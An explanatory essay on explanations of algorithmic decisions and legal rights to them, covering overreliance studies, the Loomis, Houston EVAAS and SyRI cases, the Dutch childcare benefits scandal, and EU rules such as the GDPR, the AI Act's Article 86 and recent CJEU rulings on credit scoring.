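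*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they will skip it and accept the answer. If the explanation makes a mistake obvious, they will reject the answer. In an experiment comparing several kinds of explanation, average overreliance was 0% with the kind that made errors most obvious, lower than with a written explanation, highlights or the prediction alone. This was an exploratory analysis, and the researchers say more participants are needed to confirm the zero. The theory also predicts that people will check more carefully when a correct answer earns them more.

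This theory accounts for much of the other evidence. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations improved people's correction of the AI's mistakes on book reviews by about 5%, and most of those mistakes were easy for people working alone to see. In the credit experiment, showing fewer pieces of data made a false entry slightly easier to find. But to reject a bad rule, people had to work out for themselves who deserves credit, and no explanation made that easier.

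People's knowledge also matters, because they can't check an explanation against facts they don't have. In some of the reviewed experiments, explanations helped only people who knew the subject, and laypeople tended to accept too much advice. Refused applicants usually know little about lending but know their own lives well. Our applicant can therefore check "Our records show a missed payment in March" in a few minutes, but "debt: −6" gives them almost nothing to check.

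### Explaining an unfavourable ruling

An explanation can also affect whether people challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

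The title of the press release is too strong, since an average of 4.22 is barely above the middle of the scale and 3.60 is below it. People went from distrust to near neutrality, and most probably still leaned towards an appeal. Their intentions in an imagined case may also differ from what they would do after losing a real one, with legal fees to pay.

The researchers regard the result as good news for courts. They found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel that the process was fair, and above all that the court respected them. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. That feeling has value even if it changes nothing else, since most people who lose would rather be told why. And if the ruling is right, an appeal wastes the loser's time and money as well as the court's.

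But the reported results don't distinguish correct rulings from wrong ones, so they cannot show that people became better at deciding when to appeal. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations 60% of the losers appeal, and with explanations 45% do, regardless of whether the ruling was right. The court then receives 135 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but 15 more wrong rulings go unchallenged. An explanation that improved people's judgement would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones.

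The reassurance may have had little to do with the merits of the case. A description of how the AI works, which contains nothing about the person's own evidence, lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93-point reduction from giving reasons specific to the case. Similarly, in the credit experiment, fuller explanations made people less likely to challenge decisions based on bad logic and had no significant effect on how they judged correct ones.

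Language models could also realistically make wrong rulings. Suttle and Lillis tested them as decision makers on difficult legal questions from real cases. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026) reports that the quality of the arguments could influence the models significantly. Good arguments should influence a judge to some extent, but if a skilled lawyer can win a weak case by persuading the model, the other side needs an appeal, and an explanation that discourages them from appealing does harm.

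Calling the Dublin result a success therefore seems premature. A court that wants fewer appeals has an incentive to choose the explanations that calm people best, just as a bank has an incentive to choose convenient counterfactuals. A better experiment would give people both sound and unsound rulings and measure whether explanations help them tell the two apart.

### Reliability in place of explanation

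If explanations so often fail to help, it may be better to spend the money on testing. The usual comparison is with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Patients take these drugs because there is good evidence that they work. Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, in *Social Explainability of AI*, make a similar point about flying. Most passengers know little about how a plane works and have never met the pilot, but they board because they trust the regulators and other authorities that oversee the flight. On this view, a bank should tell applicants who tested the model, how often it is wrong and who is responsible for it.

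The argument is strong only when the testing is strong, and the usual test of a predictive model is much weaker than a drug trial. A trial gives the drug to some patients and not to others, then compares what happens to the two groups. A test on held-out records covers only what happened under past practice, so it could not expose the asthma rule. A bank could run the equivalent of a trial by approving a random sample of the applicants its model refuses and seeing how many repay. This costs money, but without it the bank learns nothing about its wrongful refusals.

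A model's average accuracy also cannot show whether it made an error in one person's case, and it can mislead people about how likely such an error is. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 900 of them would repay. The model approves 870 of these and refuses 30. Of the 100 who would not repay, it refuses 80 and approves 20. It is right about 950 people, so the bank can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%. But 30 of the 110 people the model refused, or 27%, would have repaid. A refused applicant who hears "95%" will badly underestimate the chance that the bank has made a mistake.

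The bank could also publish the 27%, or give each person the model's confidence score for their case. In Bansal and colleagues' study, confidence scores helped participants as much as explanations did. This would help people decide whether an appeal is worth the effort. It wouldn't identify the 30, because everyone with the same data in their file gets the same score, including people whose file is wrong.

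The comparison with medicine is weakest here because a patient whom a drug doesn't help usually notices and can go back to the doctor to try another, while an applicant who is wrongly refused gets no sign of the mistake. Testing can show that the bank is justified in using its model, but an applicant needs evidence about their own case to overturn a refusal.

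## Human rights that depend on an explanation

When a court or public authority makes a decision, evidence about one's own case can be a matter of human rights. Several of these rights are hard to use without some kind of explanation. Some require an account of a single decision, and others require an audit, in which somebody with full access examines the whole system.

| Right | What a person must know to use it | Account of one decision | Audit of the system |
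|---|---|---|---|
| Fair hearing | The evidence against them, in enough detail to show an error | Needed | Needed if the result depends on other people's data |
| Effective remedy | That an authority has acted against them, why, and who can reverse it | Needed | Needed if the fault affects many people |
| Non-discrimination | How the system treats different groups, and whether this changed their own result | Needed for individual redress | Needed |
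| Private life | What the state does with their data, and whether that is justified | Needed only if the system singles them out | Needed |

### A sentence and a secret score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

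Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Due process under the US Constitution includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he couldn't check the scores because the company kept its formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected the argument. Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the scores inaccurate. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

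The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

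These warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't help the defendant challenge the score. A defendant can find a wrong answer among the 21 and still not know whether it changed the score. Loomis couldn't even tell whether his sex had counted for or against him. He argued that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, and the state replied that it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The first method would raise a man's rating, but the second could lower it if men generally have higher raw scores, because a score that is high for a woman may then be ordinary for a man. The court allowed the use of sex either way, because it made the predictions more accurate.

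Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused to let the company behind it file a brief. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article, argues that the court failed to protect due process. That seems right about COMPAS's weights, because nobody in the courtroom could examine them, but the scores may not have changed the defendant's sentence.

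Loomis could not check how COMPAS scored him because the company kept its formula secret. Three short rules predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, so the task did not require a formula too complex to publish. Even without publishing it, the company could have let the defence run the tool with different inputs. Changing a doubtful answer would have shown whether it affected the score, and changing Loomis's sex would have settled the dispute over how the tool used it. The defence would not have needed an approximation such as LIME.

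### Teachers who could not check their scores

A federal court in Texas was stricter a year later. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary system that compares the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The program divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, and uses the result to assign one of five ratings, with the worst for anything below −2. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it added low scores to its reasons for not renewing a contract. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

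The district couldn't check the scores either. The vendor, SAS, withheld its code from the district, and the district hired nobody to audit the results. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having much better access to the code than any teacher.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that teachers needed a chance to check their scores. It relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The appeals court in that case ruled that due process required a chance to run their own tests, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute.

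A teacher's score is difficult to check because it depends on every other teacher's score. Suppose the whole comparison consisted of five teachers whose students gained 4, 7, 7, 7 and 10 points. The average is 7. With a standard error of 1.2, the first teacher's result is (4 − 7) / 1.2 = −2.5, which gets the worst rating. If the 10 was a typing error for 5, the average falls to 6 and the first teacher's result rises to about −1.7, which gets the second-worst rating, even though nothing in this teacher's own file was wrong. Across a whole state, one such error would hardly move the average, but even a tiny change can alter a rating because −2.01 and −1.99 are rated differently. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate a single score, partly because this would mean paying for the whole analysis again and could change other teachers' results.

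The court allowed the due process claim to go forward and dismissed all the others. The teachers had also argued that EVAAS was a poor measure of good teaching, but the court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So the teachers were entitled to check the calculation, but not to a better model. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but if that secrecy made a fair hearing impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

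In October 2017 the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them, according to a union press release republished by the education writer Ravitch (2017). AFT, the national teachers' union, said this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

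Secrecy was again the main obstacle, though the many layers of calculation made the problem worse. SHAP would not have solved it, because it explains a score in the same way whether or not the score is based on a typing error. The teachers needed the code and everyone's data to repeat the calculation. Since the data includes other people's test results, an independent auditor would probably have had to repeat it for them.

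The two courts disagreed less than it seems. In Wisconsin, the score was officially one factor among several. Houston's school district also said its score was one of several factors, but its own policies and targets showed that low scores were driving teachers out. An authority without such written evidence against it could rely on a score just as heavily and still win under the Wisconsin approach.

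### Data about people whom nobody has accused

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and it applies even before an authority has decided anything about a person. This mattered for SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for welfare, tax and labour fraud. SyRI could link 17 categories of data from different authorities, including work, housing and property. Each suspicious circumstance added points, and rarer ones added more. If the total reached a cut-off, analysts reviewed the case and could issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The authorities could use the report for up to 20 months, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

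Suppose that renting several garages scores 4 points, registering several cars within a short time scores 3, and the cut-off is 6. Someone with a small repair business might do both and score 7. They could clear this up in one phone call if they knew that the report existed and what had caused it.

The government told The Hague District Court that SyRI used only "a simple decision tree", but wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might then adjust their behaviour. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the court said it could not verify any of this. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link data, but found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so it didn't strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem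 districts, and the court saw a risk that SyRI would associate fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. Without access to the model, nobody could check whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this.

The court declared the SyRI legislation unlawful and without binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, an independent UN expert on poverty who had submitted a brief to the court, called the ruling a "clear victory".

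The government itself described the model as simple, so secrecy was the only obstacle to understanding it. A counterfactual explanation in every risk report would have helped the people SyRI flagged. But SyRI also processed data about many people it did not flag, who had no adverse result to explain. They needed to know that the state had a good reason to use their data at all. The court did not insist that the model be published. It left open the possibility that other safeguards could make up for the lack of insight, and it criticised the lack of a full advance review by an independent third party. A government worried about people gaming the model could therefore keep the points secret from the public and let an independent body examine them.

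### Nationality as a risk factor

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did more damage. The state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for those with low incomes. In 2013 the tax authorities began using a model to estimate how likely each application was to be wrong. When an application got a high risk score, they immediately stopped payments and investigated. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's features was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that people without Dutch nationality got higher scores as a result. The official who handled a case could not see the information behind the score.

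Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Some lost their homes, and the scandal brought down the government. Amnesty International also found that parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer for years. An official who doesn't know why the computer flagged an application can't explain the reason to the parent.

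Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The authorities also applied harsh rules rigidly, treated minor mistakes as fraud, and had to recover enough money to pay for their new detection methods. Even a perfect explanation of the risk score would not have protected a parent from those rules, though it might have shown the parent why the investigation began and so given them grounds to object to the suspension.

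Both obstacles were present. The model adjusted itself as it processed more cases, which made its behaviour harder to follow. But the nationality feature would have been obvious from a list of the inputs, so an auditor could have found it without an explanation method.

Finding the nationality feature is enough to show that the system discriminates, but not to show which people it harmed. Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 Dutch applicants (5%) and 30 of 200 others (15%), but would flag 5% of both groups without the nationality feature. Then 10 of the 30 would have been flagged anyway, and nationality made the difference for the other 20. To identify those 20, somebody must rerun the model on each of the 30 with only the nationality changed. This counterfactual test works well here because the model uses nationality directly. It would miss discrimination through a related feature, such as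 postcode, which only a comparison of the two groups would reveal.

Individual answers of this kind would also have made redress more precise. In January 2021 the government announced a fixed amount of compensation, which Amnesty International criticised for ignoring individual circumstances and offering nothing for the discrimination itself. Broad compensation can also reach the wrong people. The ministry has compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which cites the newspaper NRC's reporting based on internal emails, memos and interviews with seven people closely involved.

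Courts are still working out who is owed what. According to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent in a ruling published on 25 November 2026. A remedy is weak if it arrives after the children have grown up. Better records of what the model did would have helped, but the delay also had political and administrative causes that no explanation could fix.

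The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia continued to use AI to look for benefit fraud, and that their algorithms appear to flag certain groups disproportionately.

### Judges who use AI

A fair hearing normally ends with a reasoned judgment, which lets the loser see why they lost and decide whether to appeal. The need for reasons is a problem for any court that wants a machine to decide cases. An opinion by the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, is quoted in the SyRI judgment. It pointed out that some algorithms predict the outcome of court cases fairly accurately, but not from the merits. They therefore cannot provide a sound legal basis for their predictions.

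For example, a model might learn that tenants without a lawyer usually lose. LIME could then correctly show that the absence of a lawyer lowered a tenant's predicted chance of winning. This would be a faithful explanation of the prediction, but lacking a lawyer is not a legal reason for the tenant to lose, and a more faithful explanation wouldn't change that.

Language models avoid this problem in a sense, because they can write legal reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the result. This matters less when a dispute is about what a statute means, because an appeal court can check the argument regardless of who or what wrote it. It matters more in sentencing, which leaves far more discretion. Loomis faced a maximum of seventeen and a half years, and a competent writer could justify many different prison terms within that range. Good reasons for one of them would not show that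 race or sex had played no part in the decision.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about the medical costs of an autistic child. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the chatbot. This order is sensible, as the apartment experiment suggested, but hard to enforce, since only the judge knows which came first.

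Abrahamson wanted judges who consider a risk score to record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case before them. That takes time, but it gives an appeal court a record to review. The court can't test a judge's bare claim that the score made no difference, because nobody can find out what the judge would have decided without it.

### The treaty on AI and the UN's position

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has drawn up a treaty on these questions, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Signing alone does not bind a country to the treaty's duties. The treaty enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it.

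The convention requires transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risks. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that relevant information is documented and given to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to the people affected. It must be enough for those people to contest a decision the system made or substantially influenced and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority, and they are entitled to procedural safeguards when a system significantly affects their rights.

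This covers both an account of one decision and an audit of the system. It would probably have helped the Houston teachers, whose scores clearly influenced their dismissals. It might not have helped Loomis, because Wisconsin could have argued that COMPAS didn't substantially influence his sentence. The convention is weaker for decisions by private companies. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country may choose whether to apply the same duties to other companies or address the risks in some other way. Our loan applicant's protection would therefore depend on their country's choice.

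The UN human rights office went further in its 2021 report on the right to privacy in the digital age. It called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist, and for a ban on uses that cannot comply with human rights law. It also urged governments to inform the people affected, allow independent audits and support research on explaining AI decisions. Under such a moratorium, the authority would have to show that a system is safe, whereas in all four cases above the people affected had to challenge a system already in use.

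### Are people owed an explanation?

Most of these cases concerned rights that existed long before machine learning. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for a more general right to explanation, which would also cover a refused loan. Her argument starts from an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with powerful institutions. It runs roughly as follows:

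1. Institutions such as employers, lenders and public authorities make decisions that shape people's lives, and people often cannot avoid dealing with them.
2. To look after their interests, people must be able to plan around an institution's rules and to object when it treats them wrongly.
3. They can do neither unless they know what the rules are and how the institution applied them.
4. This interest is important enough that institutions owe them an explanation.

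The second step covers both recourse and contesting the decision. Our applicant can't plan without knowing that debt counts double after a missed payment, or object without knowing that the bank has recorded one.

Several philosophers cited by Huang and Grote reply that such a right holds machines to a higher standard than people. Service companies, public bodies and even scientists rarely explain themselves as fully as critics of algorithms demand. A loan officer may refuse someone because of a vague bad impression and write "insufficient creditworthiness" on the form. If society tolerates that, it seems arbitrary to demand more from a model that may well be more accurate, and doing so could push institutions back towards worse human decisions.

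This objection is valid for some proposals but not for the court cases. The Texas court applied a 1982 rule about drug tests, and judges have to give reasons for a sentence whether or not they use a computer. In these settings, the algorithm had lowered the usual standard. If a headteacher had rated a teacher as ineffective, the teacher could at least have questioned the headteacher at a hearing.

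The reach of a widely used model is also a reason to expect more of it than of one official. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants who come to that desk, and another officer may decide differently, whereas a faulty model makes the same mistake about everyone it applies to, perhaps at several banks. Explaining a model can also cost less per person, because the bank can print one formula for all its customers. But the model's reach is mostly a reason for audits, since a fault that affects thousands of people is easier to find by examining their cases together.

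The other main reply is that ordinary people can't use the explanations. Grote and Paulo argue that interpreting them correctly takes knowledge of statistics and of the subject, which institutions cannot expect of the public. Taylor adds that algorithmic explanations may miss what made the difference in a case. Both claims fit the evidence on attributions, and the British credit experiment supports the first.

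Huang and Grote answer that much of this criticism does not apply to counterfactuals, because they are easy to produce and people learn to reason about what might have been sometime between the ages of five and twelve. People can therefore understand a counterfactual, but, as Huang and Grote accept, they may not get one that exposes the error.

A right to an explanation may help even people who can't assess the explanation themselves, because someone else can assess it for them. Few of the Houston teachers could have checked the code, but they had a union, lawyers and an expert in statistics, and they benefited from a right that let somebody else try. Defendants likewise have a right to see the forensic evidence against them, although most could not analyse a DNA sample. For this to work, the institution has to disclose enough for an expert to assess, which is usually more than fits in a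 letter, and people need access to an expert. A parent accused of fraud or an applicant for a small loan often can't afford one.

Other philosophers accept the conclusion but doubt that self-advocacy is enough to support it. Some think the right rests on something more fundamental, and others think it needs a second basis. Seth Lazar, for instance, focuses on the duty that public institutions owe to citizens in general to exercise their power legitimately. On this view, people whose data SyRI processed without flagging them also had a claim to know how it worked, even though they had no decision to contest and nothing to plan around.

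## What the law requires to be explained

EU law gives our refused loan applicant a right to an explanation. None of the three relevant laws prescribes a method for producing it, such as SHAP or a counterfactual search. Courts and regulators are still working out what a bank has to tell people, but the EU's highest court now requires an explanation of the person's own case that an ordinary reader can follow. This is harder to produce from a black box than from a readable model.

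### Three EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. The person can normally ask for human review, state their case and challenge the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It must do this around the time it obtains the data (Articles 13 and 14) and when the person asks (Article 15).

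The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, deals only with lending. Under Article 18, consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation if the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment. The same article of the directive limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, which should rule out information about religion.

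The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists high-risk uses in its Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on the output of almost any system on that list, and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

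| | GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A computer alone makes a significant decision | Automated processing plays a part in a credit assessment | An organisation bases a significant decision on a listed high-risk system |
| What the person can learn | The logic involved and the likely consequences | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
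| Main limit | Does not apply if a human really decides | Covers only consumer credit | Applies only as far as no other EU law gives the same right |

Suppose the formula gives our applicant 40 points, and a loan officer studies the file before refusing the loan. If the officer really considers the case, the decision isn't fully automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply. The directive still applies because the formula was involved. It doesn't cover hiring, though, so if a program ranks job candidates and a recruiter makes a genuine choice among them, a rejected candidate would have to rely on Article 86.

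Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't cover credit scoring at all, because the directive already provides the right. That is probably correct for most of what our applicant would want to know. But the exclusion applies only "to the extent" that another EU law provides the right, so a consumer might still use Article 86 to ask for something the directive leaves out. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC makes four requests, including that the EU clarify how these laws fit together and encourage companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request.

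US credit law has a simpler trigger. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty remains, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A short list of reasons can easily leave out an interaction, such as the one between our applicant's debt and missed payments. The US has no general right to an explanation, although a Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 requires one for consequential decisions.

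### When Article 86 takes effect

Most of the AI Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, which raised the question of whether it had also postponed Article 86.

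Article 86 was not formally postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended article on dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps that as the general date of application and lists the exceptions. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, and no exception mentions that chapter.

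The right to an explanation probably has no practical effect until December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed until then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also concludes that the right's practical reach depends on the later date. Annex III is already public and includes recruitment, but the postponed rule also exempts some of the listed systems, so a rejected job applicant couldn't use the list alone to show that a recruitment system is high-risk.

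Even after that date, many people may have to wait. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, including copies sold later. For example, a company might start selling recruitment software in November 2027, and an employer might buy it in 2029. If the design is still unchanged in 2030, a candidate rejected with the software's help that year would have no right under Article 86, at least on a literal reading. Much will depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

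The omnibus law did not amend the GDPR, so it left Article 22 unchanged, but proposals to amend the GDPR were also under discussion. In April 2026 the trade publication PPC Land reported that the Dutch government had raised concerns about changes that could weaken the protections against automated decisions. If those protections were weakened, our applicant would still have the directive, but people refused a job or a flat by an automated decision would lose more.

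### The dispute over the GDPR

For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an automated decision explained or only a right to know that a computer makes such decisions and roughly how. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued for the narrower reading. The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. The binding articles require information about the "logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require it around the time the organisation collects the data, usually before there is any decision, so a bank can only describe its system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so on this view it requires no more, even after the bank has refused someone a loan.

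Scholars on the other side replied that the information has to be "meaningful" to the person who receives it. Their argument seems better, because Article 22 lets people challenge a decision, and most people can hardly do that without knowing how the organisation reached it.

Some courts nevertheless preferred the narrower reading. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Correct aggregate weights may not show how a factor affected one person. If only 2% of the bank's customers have ever missed a payment, the bank can truthfully report that missed payments have little weight overall, even though our applicant lost 8 points and the loan because of the missed payment.

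Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since moved the law towards the broader reading. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Such agencies could argue that they only calculate a score and that the lender makes the decision. The lender could reply that it does not know how the agency calculated the score. Applicants could therefore be left without an explanation from either. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 can apply to the agency even when the lender issues the refusal.

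In an opinion before the ruling, the CJEU's Advocate General had also said that an explanation should include both the weight of each factor across all decisions and the reasons for the particular result. The court itself addressed the content of explanations just over a year after the ruling.

### The Austrian phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. Another court had to enforce that decision but didn't know what to order, so it asked the CJEU.

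The CJEU ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not sufficiently concise or intelligible.

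After this ruling, our bank could not satisfy the GDPR by sending the applicant its formula, even though the formula is short. A better letter would read: "We used your income of 36, your debt of 8 and a missed payment on your record. Because of the missed payment, your debt counted double. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 48 and got the loan." This tells the applicant which record to check and how the bank used it. It also avoids some of the problem seen in the British credit experiment, where people who saw the exact rule became worse at noticing that it was bad.

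The words "actually applied" matter for post-hoc explanations because a simple stand-in for a black box describes a procedure that the company did not apply, however often the two agree. The CJEU didn't rule on LIME or any other approximation, so a company could argue that a close one is good enough. But the wording gives applicants a reason to ask how the company knows that its explanation matches its model, which is easy to answer if the model is readable.

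Companies often object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Countries can't have a rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access. Somebody independent at least sees the secret material, whereas the judges in Eric Loomis's case had to consider a score without seeing how it was calculated. The authority or court will still need expert help if the material is a large neural network.

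The case also shows how hard the right can be to enforce. Few refused customers would take a dispute over €10 a month through several courts, as this one did. The CJEU only interpreted the law, so the Austrian court still had to apply it.

### Guidance and a fine in the Netherlands

Regulators can save people some effort by saying in advance what they expect. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), describes two kinds of explanation.

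People receive the general explanation without asking for it, usually before the decision. It sets out the categories of data and how much each factor counts overall. The bank could put it on the application form. People can also request a personal explanation, which covers the data used in their own case, the weight of each factor in that case and the intermediate steps. For our applicant, it could include every step of the calculation that led to the score of 40.

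The draft therefore requires both the aggregate weights that the Amsterdam court considered sufficient and an explanation of the individual result. For a model that adds up thousands of small decision trees, listing every step would be useless, so the bank would have to summarise. The regulator accepts attributions and counterfactuals for complex models but warns that companies may have to add further information. It doesn't require readable models, but a bank that has one will find it much easier to explain an individual result.

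The draft also recommends starting with a short overview of the decision, the most relevant data and the person's rights, with further detail a click away. Companies should avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found unclear. If a company writes "We may have considered your payment history", our applicant can't tell whether it did and so has nothing to dispute.

A company may limit an explanation to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the system, but it can't refuse to give one. It must identify a concrete risk and tell the person that the explanation is limited and why. If the bank fears that applicants will hide debts with relatives, it could withhold the exact weight it gives debt and still tell our applicant that a missed payment is on file.

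The same authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice dated 8 October 2026 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and it permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

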